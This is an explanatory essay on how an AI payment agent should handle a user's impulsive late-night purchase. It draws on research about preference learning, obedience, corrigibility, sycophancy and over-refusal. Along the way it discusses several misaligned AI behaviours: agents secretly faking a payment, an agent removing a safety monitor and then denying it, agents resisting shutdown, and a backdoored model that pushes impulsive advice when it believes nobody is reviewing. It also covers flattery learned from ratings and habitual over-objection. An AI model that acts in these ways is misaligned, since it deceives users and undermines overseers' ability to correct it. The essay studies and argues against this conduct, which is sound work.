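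The shift was largest for people whose views differed most from the model's. Agreement with the model on contested questions rose from 19% to 62% among Republican profiles but fell from 92% to 86% among Democrats. It rose from 54% to 76% among people earning less than $50,000 but only from 73% to 78% among those earning more than $100,000.

The two findings may have a single cause. On every subject where experts agreed, the models already shared their view, so the study can't show whether the trustee condition made models reason better about people's interests or just pulled every vote towards what the model already thought. On these subjects, the condition also clearly failed with GPT-4o-mini, the weakest of the four models, which became less aligned with expert opinion on average. Because the voters were imaginary, nobody could ask them which vote they would later have been glad of.

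These models are now old, but the larger ones showed bigger shifts than the smaller ones, so newer models may still show the effect. Mara's order is more like the contested questions than like vaccination, because there is no expert consensus on whether she should have the coat. If an agent used a model to judge what was best for her in the long run, the answer might depend on the attitude to thrift reflected in the model. The risk would be greatest for customers who live least like the people whose views the model reflects.

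### When the agent changes the preferences it is reading

So far, Mara's preferences have been hard to observe, but the agent has not changed them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers agents that can change a person's preferences. In its opening example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse all future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks for fast food. An assistant that learned to maximise her future satisfaction might find that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then eat badly and feel content about it, and all her later ratings would indicate that the assistant had served her well.

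In their mathematical model, a person's judgement of an outcome can depend on the person's state of mind, which the system can alter. They give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a believer. The first one he is shown scores −100, and each later one scores +100. A system that adds up his reactions as they happen will convert him whenever there are at least three rounds, because his later approval outweighs his first objection.

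Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would prevent this, but if he started out as a believer, the system would keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count over time. Every one either rewarded influence that people might object to or was so cautious that the system could do nothing in many situations. In Mara's case, an agent that scored itself on her satisfaction at each moment might score higher by making her care less about her savings. An agent that used only her spring preferences might keep her frugal long after she would otherwise have relaxed.

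An AI system can't tell from the formal structure which kind of influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues show that the numbers in Bob's case can also describe a change most people would welcome. An agent that made Mara more comfortable about spending might be serving a shop's interests or curing her of a needless fear of poverty, and the payments would look the same.

Armstrong and Mindermann also warn that an agent that really did serve an irrational person's preferences could often do better by taking control away from them than by leaving them the choice. It might gain as well by giving the person new preferences that are easier to satisfy. So an accurate estimate of Mara's weakness would not by itself make an agent safe to trust with her decisions.

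In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) draw on decades of psychology to argue that people often form their preferences when someone asks for them. In a classic experiment, people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard how many patients survived than when they heard how many died, although the odds were the same. Kanwal and Tran propose that designers should judge a system by how it changes people's preferences over time, including whether people endorse the changes on reflection. They report no test of this research framework, but it suggests that an agent should ask the same neutral questions each night and give more weight to what Mara said before it raised the subject.

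The agent's delays can also distort its evidence. If it holds Mara's late-night payments and she drops some because waiting is a nuisance, it may record those orders as lapses. It then starts with a higher prior that the next order is a lapse, so it delays more orders and she drops more of them. Unless it also asks whether she was glad to have dropped them, its estimate could climb from year to year even if Mara hasn't changed.

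## When to comply, surface, delay or decline

Mara's agent puts the chance that her £900 order is a lapse at 0.4. It can respond in five ways, listed here from the least forceful to the most:

1. Comply, by paying at once without comment.
2. Surface the conflict, by telling Mara openly that the order breaks her savings rule, and pay if she still wants to.
3. Hold the payment for a set time, such as overnight, and then pay unless she cancels.
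4. Decline to pay, but leave her free to pay some other way.
5. Override her in secret, for instance by reporting that it has paid when it hasn't.

Surfacing leaves the decision with Mara only if the agent accepts her first reply. An agent that repeated its question until she gave up would in effect be refusing.

The agent should never override her in secret, even if it is right that she has lapsed. At 0.4 it is more likely to be wrong, and secrecy stops her from correcting it. She can argue or use her card if it declines openly. But if it pretends to have paid, she will find out when the coat doesn't arrive, and will then have reason to doubt everything else it told her, including her balance.

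An open delay protects Mara nearly as well as a lie she agreed to in advance, and it doesn't make her distrust the agent's fault reports. People do ask friends to hide their cigarettes and lie about where they are. But if Mara had told the agent in the spring to invent a technical fault, she would remember that at 11.40 and doubt every fault it reported, including real ones.

When an agent acts in secret, people checking its work also can't tell whether it is well-meaning or disloyal. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

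### A small decision model

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers can help choose among the four open responses. Let p be the chance that the order is a lapse. As before, a lapse leaves Mara 30 units of satisfaction worse off, and a purchase she would stand by leaves her 40 units better off.

| Response | Expected loss | Reasoning | Loss at p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 30p | She loses 30 if it is a lapse and nothing otherwise | 12 |
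| Surface | 1 + 15p | Answering costs her 1 every time, and the warning stops half of all lapses | 7 |
| Hold overnight | 5 + 2p | Waiting costs her 5 every time, and one lapse in fifteen survives the night | 5.8 |
| Decline | 20(1 − p) | It stops every lapse, but she also misses half of the purchases she would have stood by | 12 |

The best response changes wherever two of these losses are equal. Complying and surfacing have equal losses when 30p = 1 + 15p, so p = 1/15 (about 0.07). Surfacing and holding have equal losses at p = 4/13 (about 0.31), and holding and declining at p = 15/22 (about 0.68). So the agent should comply if p is below 0.07, surface the conflict between 0.07 and 0.31, hold between 0.31 and 0.68, and decline above that.

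At an estimate of 0.4, the hold is best. Before the agent considered the late hour, its estimate was 0.25, and surfacing would have been best. If Mara also had a history of returning late-night purchases, the estimate would rise to 0.67, and the hold would still be slightly better than declining.

At p = 0.4, complying and declining both cost 12, about twice as much as waiting until morning. An agent that always obeys would therefore do as badly here as one that always guards the savings.

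### Whether a night's wait works

The case for the hold depends on the assumption that fourteen lapses in fifteen are over by morning. If a share s of lapses last beyond morning, the loss from the hold is 5 + 12s at p = 0.4. The loss from surfacing is 7, so the hold is better only if more than five lapses in six are over by morning.

The law already gives many buyers time to reconsider, usually after the purchase. An American federal rule allows three business days to cancel many door-to-door sales, and British buyers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery. Customers seem to rarely use these rights. The legal scholar Jeff Sovern surveyed American sellers covered by such rules and reported in 2014 that few of their customers cancelled.

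That could mean that few customers had regrets, but there are other explanations. Mara already has the coat by the time she can cancel, and people may value a thing much more once they have it, like the students who wanted $7.12 for a mug they owned. Returning the coat also takes effort now for a refund later, so present bias could lead her to put it off until after the fourteenth day.

Waiting before the purchase avoids both problems. Much of the evidence on such waits comes from American states that make people wait several days for a handgun. In 2017 Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin estimated that these laws reduced gun suicides by 7% to 11%. A 2018 study by Griffin Edwards and colleagues estimated a reduction of 2% to 5% and found no significant rise in suicides by other means. Both estimates cover whole state populations, in which many people already own a gun,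 so the effect on people trying to buy one during a crisis is presumably much larger. The studies are good evidence that some dangerous impulses pass within days, but a suicidal crisis is a poor model for an ordinary impulse purchase.

An experiment by Alex Imas, Michael Kuhn and Vera Mironova in the Democratic Republic of Congo is closer to Mara's case. People chose between a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later, and those who had to wait between hearing the options and deciding chose more patiently.

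None of this shows that a night's wait stops five lapses in six. But the model may also overstate how well surfacing works, since the messages tested by American nudge units changed behavior by only 1.4 percentage points on average. If a warning stopped one lapse in five instead of half, surfacing would cost 1 + 24p, or 10.6 at p = 0.4. The hold would then be better if it stopped just over half of all lapses. An agent could estimate how many lapses warnings and holds each stop by separately recording which orders Mara cancels after a warning and during a hold, and whether she is later glad.

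When the hold ends, Mara's charter has the agent pay unless she has cancelled, so some lapses will go through because she never got round to stopping them. If the agent instead cancelled unless she confirmed, she would miss some purchases she wanted because she never got round to confirming them. At p = 0.4 she would stand by most orders, so paying seems the better default, perhaps with a reminder in the morning while she can still cancel.

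### What the model leaves out

The model includes the inconvenience of a night's wait but leaves out the wrong of being overruled. Suppose Mara resents having her own money held against her wishes, and this adds w units of harm. The hold's total harm at p = 0.4 is then 5.8 + w, so surfacing is better if w is more than 1.2. Some people would refuse to put a number on w, arguing that an adult has a right to spend her own money and that sparing her some regret doesn't outweigh it.

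On both views, what she agreed to beforehand matters a great deal. If she asked for an overnight hold in her charter, w may be close to zero, but if she never asked for one, it may be large. This is why holding or declining normally requires a charter, while surfacing doesn't. One exception is an order that may have come from someone who has stolen her phone, when a brief hold is a way to find out who gave it.

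Some products already let users record this kind of agreement. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents for which users can write Custom Rules, with a separate check before the agents act. But a rule that Mara could lift immediately would not help at 11.40, so she would still need her charter's notice period.

The model also sets the loss from a lapse at 30, however easy the lapse is to undo. If Mara can return the coat for the price of postage, the loss might be only 6. At p = 0.4, the expected loss is then 2.4 for complying, 2.2 for surfacing and about 5.2 for holding, so the agent might as well pay and remind her a week later that she can still send the coat back. A deadline makes holding worse. If an offer really ends at midnight and she has no other way to pay, holding loses her the full 40 whenever she would have stood by the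 purchase. The expected loss is 24, twice that of paying at once when a lapse loses her 30.

Errors in p matter less for some responses than for others. Whatever the true chance of a lapse, the hold costs between 5 and 7, while complying can cost as much as 30 and declining as much as 20. If the true chance is 0.25, an agent that believes it is 0.4 will hold the payment, which costs only 0.75 more than surfacing. An agent that believes it is 0.9 will decline, which costs 15, compared with 4.75 for surfacing. An agent that doesn't trust its own estimate can therefore use a hold to limit the loss from a wrong one, provided that Mara has agreed to accept the extra cost.

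Finally, the agent needn't choose between surfacing and holding. Her charter provides for both, and her answer may change p.

### When obedience loses, and when it wins

The decision model takes p as given. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a machine that has to learn what a person wants from the same orders it is deciding whether to obey.

In their model, a person and a robot both want what is best for the person, but only the person knows what that is. In each round, the person tells the robot to take one of several actions. An action's value is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the weight the person gives it. If the action is buying a coat, the features might be the coat's price, warmth and delivery time. The person tends to order good actions but sometimes makes random mistakes, and serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones.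 An obedient robot carries out the latest order. An inferring robot estimates the weights from all the orders so far, then takes the action with the highest estimated value.

Milli and colleagues proved that an ideal robot that infers what a person wants never does worse on average than an obedient one, and that it does better unless the person always gives the best possible order. The advantage comes from combining evidence from many orders. If Mara has paid about £90 for groceries every week for a year and tonight types £900, the earlier orders are a better guide to what she wants than the last one.

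The robot can gain this advantage only by sometimes disobeying. As it learns, it disobeys more, until it follows an order only when the order is the best one. It eventually gains most from people who make many mistakes, but it takes longest to learn what they want, because their orders are less informative.

The proof assumes that the robot's model of the person is right, and a wrong model can reverse the result. The most damaging error is to leave out something the person cares about. Suppose Mara orders an expensive, thin black coat for a funeral. If an agent considers only price, warmth and delivery, no weighting of the three makes this coat the best choice, so the agent treats the order as a mistake and buys something cheaper and warmer. In simulations with such gaps, the inferring robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than the obedient one. Adding irrelevant features to its model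 was much safer. The robot then obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than the obedient one.

Milli and colleagues also found a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether its model could have explained each one separately. If the model can't explain too many of them, it is probably wrong, so the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, this check helped when features were missing and did no lasting harm when they weren't. The researchers concluded that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order, but that for now designers should make them err towards obedience.

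The result applies more easily to Mara's typing errors than to her lapses, because random mistakes tend to cancel out over many orders, but present bias pushes her the same way every night. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people's mistakes aren't random in this way, and cite work by Evans and colleagues on more realistic models.

Their robot also can't ask questions, whereas Mara's agent can get the missing feature from one reply, "It's for a funeral on Thursday." This is another reason to surface a conflict before doing anything stronger, since the agent may have misunderstood the order and asking is the easiest way to find out.

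### What lawyers, doctors and financial advisers do

Professionals have long had clients who insist on something unwise. Professional rules differ in detail, but most require a clear warning and then leave the decision to the client.

Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer must explain matters well enough for the client to make informed decisions, and must then abide by the client's decisions about the goals of the case, such as whether to settle. A lawyer who fundamentally disagrees with what a client insists on doing may withdraw, but should give the client time to find another lawyer. This is like declining while leaving the person free to act. The rules allow protective measures only if the client's capacity is diminished and serious harm is likely. The official commentary lists a "reconsideration period" as one such measure, which is very close to a hold.

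In British financial regulation, someone like Mara is an "insistent client", one who has received advice and wants the firm to arrange something else. The firm should make clear that it doesn't recommend the transaction, give its reasons and set out the risks. It should also get the client to acknowledge this, preferably in the client's own words. Mara's charter has a similar step, in which the agent asks her what has changed.

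American brokers may hold a payment for 15 business days or longer, but only if they reasonably suspect that someone is financially exploiting an older or impaired client. This rule protects clients from other people, and it does not let a broker hold a payment on the grounds that a competent client may regret it.

In Britain, a doctor has to tell patients about the risks that would matter to them, and a competent adult may refuse treatment for any reason, even if the refusal will be fatal. But patients cannot require a doctor to give a treatment that the doctor thinks is clinically wrong for them. Mara is also demanding something rather than refusing it, but the comparison is weak support for letting her agent decline. A doctor who withholds a drug relies on professional knowledge of what the drug does, and there is no equivalent expertise about whether Mara should have a coat.

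These professions therefore support surfacing but give little support to holding a competent client's money without prior agreement. They also have safeguards that an AI agent lacks. A lawyer who withdraws too readily, or a broker who freezes an account without grounds, can face a complaint or lose a licence.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

The leading developers have published rules for conflicts like Mara's. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training them. To be helpful, Claude should attend to people's immediate desires, the goals behind their requests, their unstated standards, their autonomy and their wellbeing.

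Claude should give "appropriate weight to the long-term flourishing of the user", and do so "without being paternalistic or dishonest". Askell and colleagues warn that it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interests to their long-term detriment. They accept that people will rely on Claude, as long as those people would endorse that kind of reliance on reflection. Users also have the right to make decisions about their own lives. If someone wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it as asked.

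If we apply the bug example to Mara, Claude would mention her savings rule and pay if she confirmed. Askell and colleagues also tell Claude not to make unreasonable assumptions about what people "really" want, and they treat unhelpfulness as a downside, never as automatically safe. Both points are reasons not to refuse her based on a guess.

The company that sells Mara's agent could also build in an overnight hold that she never asked for. Under the constitution, a business building on Claude can restrict Claude's default behavior and stop users from changing those restrictions, within limits set by Anthropic. Claude should generally follow an unusual restriction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, and reducing customers' regrets would probably qualify.

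One weakness of "appropriate weight" is that Mara can't predict from it what will happen at 11.40, because two Claude models could both take her flourishing seriously and respond differently. Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgement to rules, because rules fail in situations that nobody foresaw, but they concede that judgement is less predictable and harder to check. They also say that rules make most sense where errors are severe or where people would otherwise have an incentive to manipulate the model. Mara has that incentive at 11.40, since a good story might get her the money. On their reasoning, a fixed rule, which a charter supplies, seems better suited to holding payments than case-by-case judgement.

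### What OpenAI asks of GPT

OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need judgement for situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. One of the Spec's five values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

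*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes at length the passage closest to Mara's case. It warns that a model that aims only at immediate approval is of little use in situations its user didn't foresee, while one that privately decides what the user "really" wants replaces the user's judgement with its own. According to the passage, GPT should consider how the user might respond to overlooked consequences or to a chance to think more carefully. For example, before sending an angry email, GPT can mention that the user might regret it. But it should not treat its forecast of what the user will eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made".

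The agent may therefore treat its estimate, whether p is 0.4 or even 0.9, as a reason to speak to Mara, but not as her answer. This makes OpenAI's approach close to surfacing. Mowshowitz also reads it as saying that GPT should warn people that they are making a mistake, but let them make it.

According to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Spec also says that GPT must distinguish what a user has told it from what it has inferred, and that an inferred preference never overrides an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. So an agent that had only inferred Mara's thrift couldn't use it to block her order. Nor should it treat one late-night purchase as a lasting preference for spending. For costly or unclear actions, GPT should state its assumption or ask. In one of the Spec's examples, an agent that automatically pays bills checks with the user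 when a supplier's bank details have changed.

Because "protect my savings" is also an explicit instruction from Mara, the rule about inferred preferences doesn't settle which of her instructions takes priority. Versions of the Spec from 2025 let a later instruction supersede an earlier one from the same source, and Mowshowitz found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged in the new version. That would favour the 11.40 order, the default that Schrage criticises. An explicit charter might be treated differently, since it sets out in advance how the agent should handle this conflict, but a company should test this before promising customers that it works.

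Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have answers that several considerations already support, so a model doesn't learn from them what to do in difficult cases. The angry email example seems open to this objection, because hardly anyone would mind being asked "Are you sure?" once, and the question takes only a few seconds. The difficult case is a user who tells the model in the afternoon not to send anything to that person before morning, then answers "yes, send it" at midnight.

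Even clear rules only describe what a developer intends. Constantin and Cornelißen both report that OpenAI acknowledges its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. When OpenAI tested models against an earlier version, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for compliance. Newer models may do better, but a finance agent that mishandled even one in twenty held payments wouldn't protect users reliably. A company that offers Mara an overnight hold would do well to enforce it in the payment software, where an ordinary program can check the amount and the time, and have the language model explain the delay to her.

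## How open resistance differs from disobedience and from sycophancy

An agent that holds Mara's payment at 11.40 isn't necessarily disobeying her, though she may feel that it is. Suppose three agents receive her order. The first holds the payment under the charter she wrote in the spring, tells her so and says when it will pay. The second never places the order and lets her think it has. The third pays at once, tells her she deserves the coat and leaves out her savings rule. The third agent is being sycophantic, which means pleasing people now by sacrificing accuracy or their interests. We can tell the three apart by asking four questions.

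| | Holds under the charter | Quietly drops the order | Cheers her on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose goal does it serve? | Mara's savings goal | Perhaps the same goal, but she can't check | Her wish tonight, or its own approval rating |
| Is it open with her? | Yes | No | No, it omits the rule |
| Who has the last word? | Mara, after a day | The agent | Mara |
| Did she authorise it? | Yes, in the spring | No | She authorised the purchase, not the omission |

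No single question is enough to distinguish the three agents. The agent that drops the order may protect the same savings as the one with the charter, so someone who saw only Mara's bank balance couldn't tell them apart. The cheering agent leaves her in charge, so its flattery is easy to mistake for respect.

The question of who has the last word must specify a period of time. The charter agent's refusal overrides Mara's order for only one day. An agent that renewed the hold every night would take the decision away from her, even though it never formally refused her.

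An agent also disobeys when it exceeds its authorisation. Mara's charter allows a hold of only one day, so a two-day hold would be disobedience even if the agent announced it and meant to protect her savings. The AI agents that exceeded their instructions in 2026, in cases their developers disclosed, were disobedient in this sense.

### Why a helper should stay correctable

AI safety researchers worry that a system that resists its users because it is confident about what is good for them may also resist their attempts to correct it or turn it off. They call a system corrigible if it accepts correction. Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, uses the word broadly, for AI that helps people find and fix its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in effective control.

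Christiano proposes building agents that serve people's short-term preferences, but he uses the phrase in a different sense from the one in Mara's story. He means what she would, on reflection, want the agent to do next, whatever her mood at the time. This includes whether it should obey its off switch. Her savings still count, because people rank what happens next partly by its later consequences. The agent therefore need not buy every coat, even though on reflection she does like coats.

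Such an agent turns off when its principal presses the off button because that is what she prefers. Christiano thinks this doesn't require a very accurate model of a person. Even a rough model predicts that people want the off button to work and don't want to be misled.

Suppose instead that an agent adopts Mara's long-term good as its own goal, and accepts correction only because doing so usually serves that goal. Christiano argues that the two would become adversaries if its idea of her good differed slightly from hers. Say it estimates that without its help she would lapse twice a month and lose 30 units each time, so letting her switch it off would lose her 60 units a month. She wants to switch it off because she finds it too strict, but it already counts that opinion as part of her weakness. The more it overestimates the weakness, the more reason it has to keep running.

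Appealing to reflection doesn't entirely remove the problem, because an agent could ignore the off switch if it believed, rightly or wrongly, that Mara would on reflection want it to stay on. Christiano has accepted that it may be safer to make systems take correction in every case, even where the person would on reflection prefer otherwise. That seems right for a finance agent. An estimate of 0.4 may justify a night's wait that Mara agreed to, but whether the off switch works shouldn't depend on any estimate.

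Another way to keep a system correctable is to limit how far ahead its goals look. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) observes that agents whose goals look at most one step ahead are often corrigible but perform less well. They have little to gain from staying in operation, but an agent that cared only about the next minute would be bad at protecting anyone's savings. The paper proposes a way to make an agent with any goal correctable without making it less effective while nobody is trying to change it.

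### Whether the charter leaves the off switch alone

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, formalize the requirement as shutdown instructability, a variant of corrigibility in which an agent follows its overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. They prove that an agent with this property shuts down when it should, preserves the overseer's autonomy and avoids harming them.

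Mara's charter doesn't mention shutdown. Its exit clause delays any change to the charter by 24 hours, and a literal-minded agent might treat "switch yourself off" as a change and carry on until the next night. She never asked for that, so the charter needs another clause:

6. **Off switch.** If I turn you off or remove your access to my accounts, stop at once, even if you are holding a payment. As you stop, list the payments that will no longer go through.

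This opens a loophole, because at 11.45 she could delete the agent, reinstall it without a charter and have the coat ordered by midnight. A company could close the loophole by making the agent slow to remove, but then it would be selling software that resists removal. Having to reinstall the agent gives some protection, and a bank can lock the money more firmly without this danger.

Correction also includes fixing mistakes. If the agent holds a rent payment because it doesn't recognise a new landlord, Mara should be able to get this fixed without waiting a day. The agent can't release the money on her word alone, since she could also claim that it held a coat purchase by mistake, but it could check the payee against her tenancy agreement. With the new clause and a check like this, the notice period delays only changes to her own rule.

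### The guide dog's refusal

People who want machines to refuse some orders often point to guide dogs. According to the Australian health website Better Health Channel, the handler decides when to cross the road, but the dog will disobey if it spots a hazard the handler hasn't heard, such as an approaching car. Trainers teach this only after a dog has mastered ordinary commands. The Israel Guide Dog Center's *What Is Intelligent Disobedience?* (2025) describes how they then stage hazards, such as a reversing car or a drop in the pavement, and praise the dog for refusing at the right time. According to Whole Dog Journal's *Intelligent Disobedience*, the dog should stand firm however strongly the handler urges it forward.

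Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that AI systems need a similar ability and sets out five steps for it. Mara's agent would start from its standing goal of protecting her savings and work out her immediate aim, which is to buy the coat. It would then infer how she plans to get it, check whether the plan conflicts with either goal, and mediate. Mediation can mean proposing an alternative, asking a question or, if necessary, overriding the order. In one of Mirsky's examples, a guide robot could safely take the next turn but recognises that the route later reaches a dangerous crossing, so it suggests another route now. Mara's agent could likewise suggest buying the coat after payday.

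The guide dog can override a command because it hears or sees a danger its handler has missed. The handler doesn't want to walk into a car and would stop at once if they knew it was there, so refusing the command serves what they want at that moment. The same reasoning applies to an agent that has noticed that a shop is fraudulent or that Mara has forgotten a rent payment. It doesn't justify overriding her about the coat if she knows everything the agent knows. Even with the rent, the agent can simply tell her, which a dog can't do.

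In *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, Hornig and Mirsky (2026) model the handler and dog mathematically. A leader proposes moves, and a follower obeys or blocks each one. The leader can recognise a move that reaches the goal, but only the follower can tell which other moves are harmful. The follower earns a point for blocking a harmful move and loses a point for blocking any other. Hornig and Mirsky show that if a safe path to the goal exists, the leader and follower reach the goal when both play optimally.

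If there is no such path, the players are in a "safety trap". The leader keeps proposing harmful moves and the follower keeps blocking them, so the follower collects points for ever while the leader makes no progress. A company that scored its savings agent on the number of lapses it stopped would create a similar incentive, because the agent would score highest with a customer who was tempted every night and never got better at resisting. The model also assumes that the follower always knows which moves are harmful, but Mara's agent doesn't know whether the coat would harm her.

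Some behaviour that Mirsky includes under intelligent disobedience would fail the four tests, such as a grammar checker correcting a critical error in a legal document even after the user has dismissed the correction. Even if the correction is right, the checker has taken the final decision away from the person whose document it is. Mirsky does say that researchers should begin with cases where the person and the machine share their goals, that the boundaries should be clear, and that human designers should keep ultimate control. But designers can have control that users lack. For example, a company might be able to stop Mara's agent at any time while she could not.

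### How training on approval produces flattery

Mirsky also counts reducing sycophancy as a form of disobedience. After an update made ChatGPT excessively agreeable, OpenAI added checks for sycophancy to its testing, and Mirsky argues that a less agreeable model overrides its users' implicit command to agree with them. This stretches the word "disobedience" too far, because few people who ask whether a plan is sound are ordering the model to say yes. Mara can also still buy the coat after hearing an unwelcome fact about her balance.

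The flattery comes largely from training on people's ratings. Developers commonly use these ratings to train a preference model, which predicts which of two answers people will choose, and then use its scores as the assistant's reward. Suppose people see two replies to a late-night order, one mentioning the savings rule and one complimenting the coat, and 60% prefer the compliment. The preference model will tend to score the compliment higher. An assistant that learns to maximize its score will then give the compliment nearly every time, so a mild taste for flattery among raters can become a fixed habit in the model.

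*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to an assumption that people's immediate preferences are a good guide to what will benefit them over time. Ratings immediately reflect comfort and quick answers, but not a gradual loss of skill or confidence. Developers now also train models on written principles, but Denton and colleagues point out that these methods still generally judge one answer at a time. Collecting ratings after people have seen the consequences, as Liang and colleagues did, addresses the problem more directly.

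### What people approve of in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of the problem in ordinary use, covering 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, Sharma and colleagues had language models read and rate the conversations. One model filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three dangers: that the user would come to believe something false, hand over moral judgements to the AI, or hand over decisions that depend on the user's own values. They call this disempowerment potential, because they could usually see only that a conversation might have such an effect. On a test set, more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's.

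Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, potential for false beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software. The AI most often risked distorting beliefs through sycophantic validation, which was much more common than outright invention. In some conversations it confirmed elaborate stories of persecution, and in others it wrote romantic messages for people to send word for word. Some of them came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition.

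Sharma and colleagues examined how users rated such conversations, using a separate sample of more than 500,000 that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when users showed signs of having already acted against their own values, often by saying they regretted it. But it was above average when users had adopted a false belief and acted on it, presumably because most of them hadn't realized the belief was false.

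This fits the case against immediate approval, but it doesn't prove that people liked the disempowering part. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different answer. People who rate conversations may also not be typical users. Sharma and colleagues add that the ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer to someone else, not just a passing weakness.

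They also directly tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each and had the model score them. Choosing the highest-scoring answers didn't change the share of disempowering ones much, so the model neither strongly rewarded the behaviour nor reliably discouraged it.

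### What flattering advice does to people

An assistant can flatter a user without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models an assistant that picks examples to fit what the user already believes instead of drawing them fairly from the world. Even a perfectly rational person who took these examples for a fair sample would grow more confident without getting any closer to the truth. In an experiment with number sequences that followed a hidden rule, people who used an ordinary GPT model became more confident over three rounds. People who were given random sequences that obeyed the rule had to deal with examples they hadn't expected. If Mara asks for reasons to buy the coat, an assistant could mislead her in the same way by giving her five true ones.

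Advice from a somewhat sycophantic AI can still do more good than harm. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people AI advice in 30 kinds of decision. The AI used flattering language and offered more considerations on the side people already leaned towards, but its advice on average moved them away from their initial leanings. The vast majority of experts surveyed had failed to predict this. The advice contained enough new information to outweigh the flattery, though making the AI more sycophantic weakened the effect. Mara is giving an order at 11.40, not asking for advice, so she would not get this benefit from an agent that just pays without telling her anything.

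Sycophancy's effects on people's relationships may build up more slowly. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people either to discuss personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI every other day for three weeks, or to have no such conversations. By the end, people with the sycophantic version were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, although they spent no less time with other people. These differences are small, but they appeared within three weeks.

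The evidence on whether people want flattery is mixed. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 other people try all three versions without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants did not prefer more sycophancy. The results may differ because someone describing a painful quarrel may want comfort more than someone choosing between two investments. Mara's order could be either kind of case, since she may simply want a coat or may be ordering it after a terrible day.

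How an agent states an unwelcome fact also seems to matter. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people gave an "objective" AI an average of 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version. But the ordinary version did not differ significantly from the two sycophantic ones on either measure. Since people rated the AI lower for being detached but not clearly higher for extra flattery, a company could probably avoid both without annoying its customers. Labelling the flattery would be a poor substitute for removing it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three kinds of label and found that they changed people's opinion of the AI without reducing its effect on them.

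### Testing for advice that favours immediate gratification

A developer could also test for the problem directly by asking a model for advice and scoring how far it favours a quick reward. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses such a test, in which another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100. A good answer recommends the option that is better in the long term, without lecturing.

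Kane and colleagues tested whether an auditor could catch a model that hides this behaviour. They trained a small model to recommend harmful quick fixes only when told in its instructions that nobody would review its answers. Ten standard techniques for exposing hidden behaviour failed to distinguish it from a control model. They then trained 5% of each model's parameters on 450 blatant examples of impulsive advice, and the model with the hidden behaviour learned to give such advice faster than the control. The same method exposed hidden sycophancy. A finance agent could therefore give sensible advice in every ordinary test and still urge customers to spend when there were signs that nobody was checking.

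These models were built for the purpose, so their scores don't show how the assistants people use would perform. The scoring also assumes that the long-term option is better. Keinan and Kivetz's research suggests that some people need encouragement to take a holiday, and a model with a perfect score might keep telling them to save.

### Refusing and arguing too much

An agent that developers have trained hard against flattery can object too much. It might refuse to order wine, lecture the user about saving with every coffee order, or find fault with each purchase to show its independence. Constant objections also don't help the user recognize a lapse. Suppose the agent objects to nine in ten of Mara's lapses and to nine in ten of the purchases she would stand by. An objection then leaves the probability of a lapse at 0.4, the same as before, and she will soon learn to ignore it. In Ibrahim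 and colleagues' three-week study, people reported stronger intentions to follow the sycophantic AI's advice than the challenging one's, so an agent that argues all the time may lose the influence it needs for the few orders that matter.

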